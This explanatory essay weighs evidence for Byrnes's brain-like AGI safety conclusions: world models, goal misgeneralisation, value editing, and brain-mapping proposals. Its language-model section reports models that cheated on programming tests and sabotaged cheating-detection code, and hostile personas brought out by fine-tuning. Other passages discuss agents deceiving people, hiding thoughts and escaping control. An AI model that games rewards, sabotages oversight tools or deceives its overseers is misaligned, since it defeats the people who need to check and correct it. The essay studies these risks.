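Dreamer 4, the latest version listed on Hafner's website, learns in a different order. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. They then added parts that predict rewards and choose actions. In the final stage, the agent practised in simulations generated by the world model, while the main network stayed fixed and only the actor and critic changed. The agent never played the real game during training.

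This is the closest an artificial agent has come to the value inference, because the values attach to an existing world model. The researchers also kept the agent's current task from directly influencing the world model's predictions, since the model might otherwise learn to predict diamonds whenever someone asked for them.

The agent learned about the world mostly by watching video. When the researchers hid the players' keyboard and mouse actions for all but 100 hours of the video, the model kept 85% or 100% of the gain in prediction accuracy from having all the actions, depending on the measure. It could also predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game where it had been trained on video without actions. People who tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, succeeded at 14.

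In 1,000 games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. These games were harder than the third Dreamer's because the agent had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. But it also had more help, since it had learned from human players and a fixed series of prompts specified which item to pursue next.

That help complicates the case for the reward inference. Before practising inside its learned world model, Dreamer 4 learned to copy human players. Another agent, built on a Google model already trained on text and pictures, learned the game only by copying players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Machines can therefore learn goal-directed behaviour by imitation, without reward. Reward made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful, especially at the harder stages, but much of its behaviour came from people. The result fits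 the view that motives can come from culture, although Byrnes denies that brains can imitate in this way.

Dreamer 4's reward came from the game's records of when a player obtained an item. Programmers know in advance what such records mean, just as they know what a robot's battery sensor measures. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't weaken conclusion B, which concerns goals that exist only as learned concepts.

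### A coin at the end of the level

Even when programmers write exactly the reward they want, the agent may learn to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

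The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

How often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a report on a similar experiment, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

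The formula for a Thought Assessor shows how this can happen. Suppose the wall produces an activity of 3 in the agent's network and the coin an activity of 1, because the wall is bigger. Both connections start at zero. Since each connection changes in proportion to the activity of its input, the wall's connection always grows three times as fast. Learning stops when the forecast equals the reward:

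3 × 3 (wall) + 1 × 1 (coin) = 10

The wall now accounts for nine tenths of the agent's reward forecast, though it never contributed to the reward. Unlike the paper hat at the party, the wall always appears with the reward, so the agent never makes a prediction error that would correct the value it gives the wall.

A few levels with the coin elsewhere produce very large prediction errors, because a coin on its own brings 10 points when the agent expected 1, and a wall on its own brings nothing when it expected 9. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level went for coins anywhere in it.

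Varying the training levels doesn't always work so well. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they scattered the cheese over a larger region during training, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues favoured training levels in which an agent did much worse than it could have. This made agents more likely to learn the intended goal when few levels distinguished it from the wrong one.

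Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys. It got a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. Keys had become attractive because the agent had used them to open chests during training. We would expect this if values attach to whatever predicts reward.

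In the coin agent, the critic, the part that forecast value, didn't fully control behaviour. It gave its highest values to scenes next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference across 950 images. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it should have stayed beside the wall if it was following its critic. Instead, it kept running to the right on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall. Neither the agent's behaviour nor its critic's values reflected the importance of the coin. If the brain's value predictions and habits can also differ in this way, recording a value signal may not show what an animal will do in a new situation.

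These results require a change to conclusion A, that an AGI's motives depend on the reward its designers write. The programmers wrote the right reward but the agent learned the wrong motive, so motives must also depend on what the agent experiences and which features it learns most easily. Byrnes allows for this in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, where he asks what programmers should put in the reward function together with the training environment and other design choices. The point also applies to his hope of copying human social drives. Even perfectly copied drives could attach to the wrong concept if the machine's upbringing never separated people from something that usually accompanies them.

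### What a world model would change

The coin and maze experiments are several years old, and their agents had no explicit world model. The agents were networks trained with a standard method called PPO to choose an action from the current image. No one appears to have published a test of a Dreamer agent on levels where the coin has moved, though the third version of Dreamer did learn to play ordinary CoinRun.

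A world model might help because the agent would probably learn to represent the coin separately from the wall, at least if it had to reconstruct both. But separate representations wouldn't show which one the reward was for. If the two always appeared together during training, the reward predictor could learn to rely on either. If it relied on the wall, training on the world model's simulated experience would strengthen the mistake.

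Researchers could find where the error begins by training Dreamer with the coin always beside the wall, then showing it each one separately and checking the outputs of the reward predictor, the critic and the actor. If all three favoured the wall, the error would have begun in the reward predictor. If the reward predictor favoured the coin but the agent still ran to the wall, training on imagined experience would have failed to pass on the correct reward. Either result would be consistent with the value inference, but the first would be worse for safety, because no amount of thinking could correct the goal.

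New experience might correct a mistaken goal. In the 2023 CoinRun report, an agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, though it got no information about reward there. It learned to go back for coins in places where the standard agent got stuck. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, as Byrnes emphasises, but its designers would have to make sure that it met situations that could correct a mistaken goal before that goal did any harm.

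### Moving the cheese inside the network

Most of these experiments infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one of the maze agents. Their co-author Alex Turner had earlier made his own version of the genome-access argument. The agent had learned to find cheese in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

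In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers identified the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated. A simple formula based on three distances predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. The network seems to have contained two goals, and the agent's surroundings affected which one controlled its behaviour.

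About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 grids, or channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activity where the cheese was. To check that these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the choice changed in 11%.

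They could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the corresponding part of the maze. This worked better for some places than others. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

This is good evidence that at least one artificial agent keeps its goal partly separate from how it gets there. The researchers changed the apparent position of the cheese, and the rest of the network handled the navigation without being taught a route to the new place. The value inference needs a similar arrangement, in which a value attached to one concept can draw on everything else the agent knows.

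The experiment also shows that people can sometimes locate a goal after training. This doesn't contradict conclusion B, because nobody could have said beforehand which 11 channels would track the cheese. The researchers changed only the cheese location represented in the agent's network. Making the agent pursue something other than cheese would have been harder, and a channel for "honesty" wouldn't look like a map with a bright spot.

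### Traits in language models

Language models also learn concepts before they receive rewards. They first learn to predict text, much of it written by people. Their developers then train them further on examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that people or programs rate highly. The network that learned to predict what people write also produces the behaviour, whereas Dreamer has a separate actor that starts with no aims. A language model therefore begins with a large stock of human characters and motives to imitate.

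Further training on a narrow task can bring out one of these characters. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They asked the trained model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. Nature published a version of the work in January 2026.

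In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write similar code but did not become hostile, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. It also mattered whether writing the code betrayed the user.

In June 2025, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models and found a pattern of activity they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. In the model's original training text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Soon afterwards, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues measured similar patterns for evil, flattery and making things up in two smaller models. Models that training had shifted further along one of these patterns showed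 the matching trait more strongly, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

Those results come mostly from training on examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from training with reward. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

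They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded actions were nearly the same in both versions, but the instructions changed what those actions meant. Reward apparently strengthened the concept that best described the behaviour, which was a dishonest character in the first version and something closer to an obedient one in the second.

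This supports part of the value inference. Training can attach a tendency to a concept that the model already has, and the tendency then spreads to situations that seem unrelated on the surface. We would expect something similar from the formula for a Thought Assessor, because changing what the learner is thinking about changes *c*, and therefore which connections the reward strengthens. But the comparison is loose, because these models have no innate drives and training changed the network that predicts text rather than a separate predictor of reward.

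The evidence also points to a different origin of values. The experiment with insecure code used no reward. The hostile character came from text that people had written, and a few thousand examples were enough to bring it out. So at least some machines can acquire humanlike traits by imitation, which is how people acquire them according to the rival to the reward inference. It doesn't follow that children do the same. Someone who watches a film about a murderer learns to predict murderers without becoming more likely to kill, presumably because people's predictions don't turn directly into actions.

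Byrnes thinks this difference makes language models a poor guide to brain-like AGI. In his 2026 update he accepts that imitation may help them follow instructions sensibly, but argues that it also limits them to roughly what people can already work out. On his view, an AGI that went far beyond people would have to learn in another way and would lose that benefit. None of the experiments on traits tests this argument about what AI can achieve. The cheating experiment does show that learning from imitation and learning from reward can mix, because a model that started with imitation generalised from its rewards in a way that depended on human concepts of honesty. A brain-like AGI that began by reading a great deal might do the same if it had a comparable way of turning text into behaviour.

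### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long criticised the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It resembles Byrnes's model of the brain closely enough to serve as a test of it. The agent would have a learned world model and would choose whatever actions it predicted would lead to the lowest cost. The cost of a situation *s* has two parts:

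cost(*s*) = intrinsic cost(*s*) + critic(*s*)

Designers would write the intrinsic cost, and learning could never change it. LeCun compares it to pain, pleasure and hunger. The critic would learn to forecast future intrinsic costs, so it would do roughly the same job as Byrnes's valence assessor. LeCun suggests that designers could make an agent curious by lowering the cost of new situations, and empathetic by lowering the cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby.

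Byrnes replied in 2023 that the design has an unsolved safety problem. He accepts that such an agent could be kind if someone found the right intrinsic cost. But LeCun's paper gives no code for that cost and no detailed argument that the drives it mentions would make an agent kind or easy to control. Byrnes argues that an agent with those drives would probably be indifferent to human welfare and would have reasons to deceive people and escape their control.

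The proposal to reward joy shows why this is difficult. If the designers write a simple smile detector, the agent may do best by making people smile whatever they feel. If they train a better detector on labelled examples of joy, it could make the same kind of mistake as the coin agent and respond to laughter or parties instead. Since the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed, nobody would correct the detector later, while the agent would keep getting better at finding situations that fool it. LeCun could answer that designers would add other costs as guardrails and improve them through testing, as engineers do with other machines. That may work for mistakes that show up in a laboratory, but Byrnes is more worried about an agent capable enough to hide them.

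Researchers have built parts of the design. In June 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot video. It let a robot arm pick up and move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories. But the cost was only the difference between the predicted situation and a picture of the goal supplied by a person. The robot had no intrinsic costs resembling drives, so its success is evidence about learned world models but has very little bearing on Byrnes's objection.

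A fairer test would use a simulated town whose residents have a hidden level of welfare. Researchers would write a social cost in advance, based only on what the agent could perceive, such as residents' faces and voices. During training, residents would look happy when their welfare was high. Later the researchers would introduce a drug that makes residents smile while it harms them, and let the agent learn what the drug does. They would repeat the test with several different social costs and with agents of increasing ability.

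If agents with a particular social cost kept refusing to use the drug as they got better at planning, LeCun would have an answer to Byrnes, and conclusion C would look more promising. If weak agents helped the residents but stronger ones drugged them, Byrnes's objection would hold for that cost. Good behaviour from weak agents alone would be the least informative result, because an agent that can't work out how to exploit its reward will look the same as one that wouldn't exploit it even if it could.

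## Which findings would change the safety conclusions and which only the anatomy

If researchers proved that the whole amygdala works from birth, Byrnes would have to revise his account of brain anatomy, but someone writing a reward function for an AGI would have no reason to change that function. A dispute matters for safety if a possible result would overturn any of the three conclusions. Conclusion A is that an AGI's motives depend on the reward its designers write, and that concern for people doesn't arise automatically. Conclusion B is that designers can't point in advance to a goal that exists only as a learned concept. Conclusion C is that copying human social drives is a possible route to good motives.

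Researchers already have some evidence for a version of the amygdala result. The other findings in this table are hypothetical:

| Possible finding | Inference it bears on | Conclusion affected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the amygdala works before any learning | World-model | None | The boundary between the two subsystems moves |
| Cell types grow no faster than neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem | None directly | None | Byrnes loses a supporting argument |
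| Dopamine teaches by looking back from rewards | Value | None | Thought Assessors need a different learning rule |
| A cortex that was silent throughout development recognises faces at once | World-model | B and C | B fails for faces, and designers may have to copy part of the cortex along with the drives |
| Animals innately dislike theft | World-model and value | B | Weaker, with a mechanism to copy |
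| Children acquire concern for others by imitation, with no drive behind it | Reward | A and C | A weakens and C loses its point |
| Researchers find a human circuit for compassion and its trigger | Reward and value (supports both) | C | Stronger |
| Kind people reliably stop caring about others once nobody can stop them | None | C | Weaker |
| Agents with a copied social drive stay kind as they get better at planning | None | C | Stronger |
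| Researchers raise the value of a concept in a trained agent, and it keeps pursuing that concept as it learns | Value (supports it) | B | Still true, but much less important |

### Amygdala, theft and culture

Part of the amygdala already seems to be hardwired, since mice need it to avoid fox odour the first time they smell it. If the rest turned out to be hardwired too, conclusion A would stand, because the amygdala would be another place where the genome determines what is good or bad for the animal, and an AGI's designers would still have to write something equivalent. B would stand too, because a hardwired region can respond to an odour that arrives on a labelled line, but there is no such line for debt or honesty. C would also stand, though anyone hoping to copy human social drives would have one more region to study. The finding would matter for safety only if the amygdala also responded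 to something that no sensor can detect.

An innate dislike of theft would be a finding of that kind. Byrnes bases B on the claim that the genome can't find a learned concept, so one clear counterexample would show a flaw in his argument. How much B weakened would depend on how evolution had produced the dislike. If a crude detector of angry cries had trained a finer detector of theft, nothing would change, because Byrnes already allows innate signals to train the brain in this way. But if spontaneous activity before birth had taught every monkey's cortex the same concept in the same place, designers could try something similar by training an AGI on artificial examples first and attaching a value to the resulting concept before the AGI learned about anything else.

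If the cortex came prewired, like a pretrained network, designers could copy evolution more directly. They could train one network, find its concept of theft, however long that took, and start every later AGI from a copy. In principle they could do this whatever biologists discover, because engineers can copy a trained network, which evolution can't do with an adult brain. B is therefore already weaker for engineers than for the genome. But nobody knows whether the concept would stay in the same place in the network and keep its meaning as each copy went on learning. An animal that kept an innate value on an abstract concept all its life would be some evidence that this is possible.

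The consequences would be larger if human concern for others came mainly from culture. Conclusion A would weaken, because a brain-like AGI might pick up concern from the people who raised it, whatever reward its designers wrote. Conclusion C would lose its point, since there would be no innate social drives worth copying.

Much depends, though, on how children copy other people's aims. They might need an innate drive to resemble the adults around them, much as a young finch seems to need one to match the song he remembers. Designers would then have to write that drive, so A would still hold, and C would become a plan to copy one drive instead of many. A would be seriously weakened only if people adopted one another's aims as a by-product of learning to predict one another, as language models partly do. Even then, an AGI could pick up cruelty as easily as kindness, so its designers would have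 to choose carefully whom it learned from.

C could also fail even if Byrnes is right about the brain. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, he says his biggest concern about copying human social drives is probably that they may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. A brain-like AGI might think far faster than people and have no equals. No cell atlas or wiring diagram can resolve this concern. Studies of people with unchecked power might help a little, but even a dictator thinks at human speed and depends on other people.

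### How much a result should change anyone's mind

A finding can bear on an important conclusion and still be too weak to change it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × *P*(*E* | inference) / *P*(*E* | rival)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that human concern for others needs innate social drives and a 40% chance that it comes from culture alone. The odds in favour of innate drives are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

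A weak test is to look in rats for the isolation neurons already found in mice. A stronger test is whether people's guilt depends on the consequences, as it should if guilt is a learned forecast, or on other people's example.

| Result | Probability if drives are innate | Probability if culture is enough | Ratio | Chance of innate drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats have the neurons | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 64% |
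| Rats lack the neurons | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 38% |
| Guilt follows consequences | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 92% |
| Guilt follows example | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 25% |

Finding the neurons in rats would make little difference, because people who think morals come from culture would mostly expect rats to have those neurons too. Failing to find them would matter more, but both sides think that unlikely.

Combining many weak tests can overstate the evidence. If researchers found isolation neurons in ten rodent species, multiplying together a ratio of 1.2 for each species would give a combined ratio of about 6.2. That would raise the probability to 90%, almost as high as after the strong test.

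This would be a mistake, because the results aren't independent. Rodents inherited much of their hypothalamus from a common ancestor, so if one species has the neurons, the others probably do too, whichever view is right. The ratio for each later species has to take the earlier results into account. If the next result has a probability of 0.97 on one view and 0.95 on the other, its ratio is only 1.02. Nine such results after the first would bring the probability to 68%.

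The existing evidence also overlaps. The two atlases of mouse cell types agree, but both are based on RNA counts from adult laboratory mice, so a flaw in that method could have caused the same error in both. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reuses the atlas data and adopts Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. Treating all three as separate confirmations of Byrnes's theory counts much of the same evidence three times.

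### Raising the value of a concept

Byrnes has suggested that designers who can't point to a concept in advance could get around conclusion B by waiting until the AGI has learned it, then directly raising the concept's value.

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) introduces the idea with a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, and starts to like moon trading cards and the idea of going there. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

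value of thought = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

Here each *v* is the value of one concept and each *a* is its share of the person's attention. Suppose someone pictures a poster of the moon and gives the moon 0.6 of their attention and the poster 0.4. If the moon is worth 0 and the poster 1, the thought is worth 0.4. If the moon's value rises to 10, the thought is worth 6.4. Plans are thoughts too, so a trip to the moon becomes more attractive even though no one has ever rewarded it.

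Byrnes uses the concept "human flourishing" as his example for an AGI. The AGI would first learn about the world, including a lot of human language. Its designers would then look for the activity that occurs in the AGI when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and they would need to check that this activity represents the idea and not just a person saying the words. They would then give that activity a very high value and set the other values to zero or let them fade. The AGI would still need to want useful things such as a charged battery, so its learning algorithm would pass some value on to whatever helped people flourish.

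He has a practical reason for not choosing "being helpful" instead. To find that concept, designers would have to identify a moment when the AGI was being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell sincerity from pretence by watching it. They can find "human flourishing" while the AGI is only watching videos.

Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because he has no strong reason to think it would work or that it would fail. The designers would have to step in after the AGI understood the concept but before it could hide its thoughts from them or resist them. The AGI might come to value the steps towards its goal enough that they competed with the goal itself. The concept is also a loose bundle of associations, which might stop fitting together as the AGI learned more. For example, the AGI might decide that people who greatly altered their own biology no longer counted as human, and try to stop people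 from doing so. By the end of 2025, Byrnes particularly disliked how badly the plan fits with an AGI that never stops learning.

One reader objected that people can only value what they can perceive. In the reader's example, someone who wants to protect the moon but thinks it is a paper circle on the ceiling will protect the paper. If a friend corrects him, he'll judge the correction by the values he already has, and may reject it because the real moon is much harder to protect. Byrnes replied that people can care about things they can't see, but he agreed that an AGI could end up with a mistaken goal even if its designers followed all his instructions.

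*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* calls the proposal one of the two most specific and practical alignment plans its author has found, but also warns that promising but untested plans could become an excuse to develop more capable AI at full speed.

The plan could fail if an agent's values don't control what it does. The agent that learned to run towards coins kept moving right even when its critic gave the highest values to staying beside the wall. In Dreamer, the critic only helps to train the actor, so editing the critic wouldn't change the agent's behaviour until the actor had trained with it. Mice also seem to have dopamine signals that strengthen habits regardless of reward. If a brain-like AGI relied heavily on such habits, changing its values might have little effect on its behaviour.

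The plan would also fail if values don't combine in roughly the way Byrnes assumes. People can like two foods and hate them together, so the value of a combination can't always be the average of its parts' values. An AGI that values human flourishing highly might therefore not value the plans that would bring it about.

Researchers could test both problems without a brain map or an AGI. They would build an agent that chooses between imagined plans by their value, and train it in a simulated world with many kinds of objects. Then they would pick a concept that had never brought the agent reward, such as healthy animals, and raise the value the agent gives it. The agent should start making new plans to keep animals healthy, instead of just standing near healthy ones. As the agent kept learning, the researchers would add things that separate the concept from its usual signs, such as robotic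 animals or a drug that makes sick animals look well.

If the agent kept protecting real animals, designers would have a way around B, at least for agents of that kind. If its goal drifted whenever it learned something new, the plan would have a serious problem, because an AGI would learn far more than it could in a simulated world.

### If AGI isn't brain-like

The findings matter for AI safety only if someone builds AGI on roughly the principles that Byrnes attributes to the brain.

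*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* argues that language models are a long way from AGI because they still need people to assign their tasks and keep large projects on track. Its example of something they can't do without human help is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. It also points out that people invented language, science and a world economy from nothing, and expresses doubt that billions of today's language models could do the same in thousands of years.

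He admits that his prediction is a guess. At the end of 2025, he expected language models to stop improving before they reached AGI, but conceded that they were still improving. He also argues that since nobody knows which kind of algorithm will become AGI, safety researchers should prepare for several, and far fewer of them work on the brain-like kind. This is a good reason to study brain-like AGI even for someone who thinks it fairly unlikely.

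Adam Marblestone, the former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who wrote the account in Asterisk, is less sure that language models will fall short. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said he had no very strong claim that they can't reach AGI. He doubts them partly because they look so unlike brains. He concedes in Asterisk that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models are enough to reach AGI.

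The record up to October 2026 shows no sign of the plateau that Byrnes expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most that its current tasks can reliably measure.

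Tasks of that length are still far short of running a company alone for years. Byrnes can still say that the systems fail his test, though by a smaller margin than when he proposed it.

The distinction between language models and brain-like AGI may also become less clear. In a comment on his 2023 plan, Byrnes said that training chatbots on human ratings was a very small step towards the kind of agent he worries about. He thought his plan might become directly relevant if developers went much further in that direction.

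Suppose someone gives brain-like AGI a 30% chance of arriving first and is 90% sure that A would be true of it. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance that both hold is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Perfect evidence about the brain could raise that to at most 30%, so this person would learn more from finding out what kind of system will become AGI.

### Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes thinks the order of discoveries in neuroscience matters. If neuroscientists work out how the cortex learns before they know how the brain computes reward, engineers may be able to build a powerful brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about people. He thinks the field is heading that way because the researchers who are best at algorithms mostly study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He therefore wants maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

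Marblestone also wants brain maps, partly because neuroscientists still can't answer basic questions, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal a brain has. Answering each question with its own experiments would take an extremely long time, but one map could help with many of them. He would like to map a whole mouse brain, the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, and the human Steering Subsystem.

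In *Mapping the brain for alignment*, published by the American think tank IFP, Marblestone and Payne ask Congress to fund part of this work. The $150 million, five-year project would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. The first complete mouse map would be ready after two years. In the fourth year, alignment researchers would join a public event to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour.

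These maps would mostly bear on conclusion C. They could reveal a circuit that voles have and mice lack, but researchers would still have to switch it on and off in living animals to learn whether it makes company rewarding. Voles also differ from mice in many other ways, so a closely related vole that doesn't form pairs would be a better comparison. With only one brain from most of the species, researchers would struggle to tell species differences from individual ones. In flies, many weak connections appeared in one animal and not the other.

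The maps would do little to settle whether human morals come from culture, a question that matters more for A. Silencing isolation neurons in mouse pups would test the role of innate drives more directly, and a single laboratory could probably afford it.

Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain vary widely. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives figures from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. Imaging the brain with electron microscopes would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's mistakes would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the correction work at about 100,000 person-years. Marblestone and Payne think a map could soon cost about $30 million, which would reduce the total by a factor of 240 to 710.

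Most of the savings would have to come from the correction work, which E11 Bio (2024) says accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is developing a cheaper method that labels neurons with molecular barcodes, which should help software recognise pieces of the same cell. Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded its parent organisation, so both have an interest in the method. Their $30 million figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

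Letting more people correct the maps could also help. According to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025), the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex let any interested neuroscientist correct the map, and citizen scientists later helped with the map of the fly brain. But a map of a whole mouse brain would need far more correction than either.

Existing projects don't follow Byrnes's order. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes a project that will map 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, to show that the method could work on the whole brain. The researchers chose the hippocampal formation, which is part of the Learning Subsystem. According to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, the NIH is funding several such trials before anyone attempts a whole mouse brain.

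A human brain is much harder to map. Zimmer (2025), in the New York Times, quotes Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on the map of mouse cortex, as saying that it feels beyond what is possible at the moment. Marblestone would avoid most of the problem by mapping only the human Steering Subsystem, which Byrnes estimates is less than a tenth of the brain. A human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, so a tenth of it equals 100 mouse brains, which would cost $3 billion to map at $30 million each. The cost would be lower if the subsystem is much smaller than a tenth of the brain, as it may well be.

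Even with the money, the maps might come too late. Wellcome suggested a goal of 10 to 15 years for the mouse map, which means between 2033 and 2038. Marblestone told Patel that the work would make little practical difference if transformative AI arrived around 2027, though he thinks it is more likely about ten years away. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but admits it could arrive outside that range. If the faster forecasts are right, only a cheap method that works almost immediately would help.

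The maps could also help people build the kind of AGI that Byrnes fears. Marblestone hopes that wiring diagrams will narrow down how the cortex learns, and thinks companies might pay for them if someone can credibly link them to AI. Byrnes expects them to help only slightly in understanding the cortex, and sees that as an advantage because he would like that discovery to come later. If Marblestone is right about how much they would help, mapping whole brains is riskier than Byrnes thinks. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would avoid much of that risk and cost far less, but companies that want to know how the cortex learns would have little reason to fund it.
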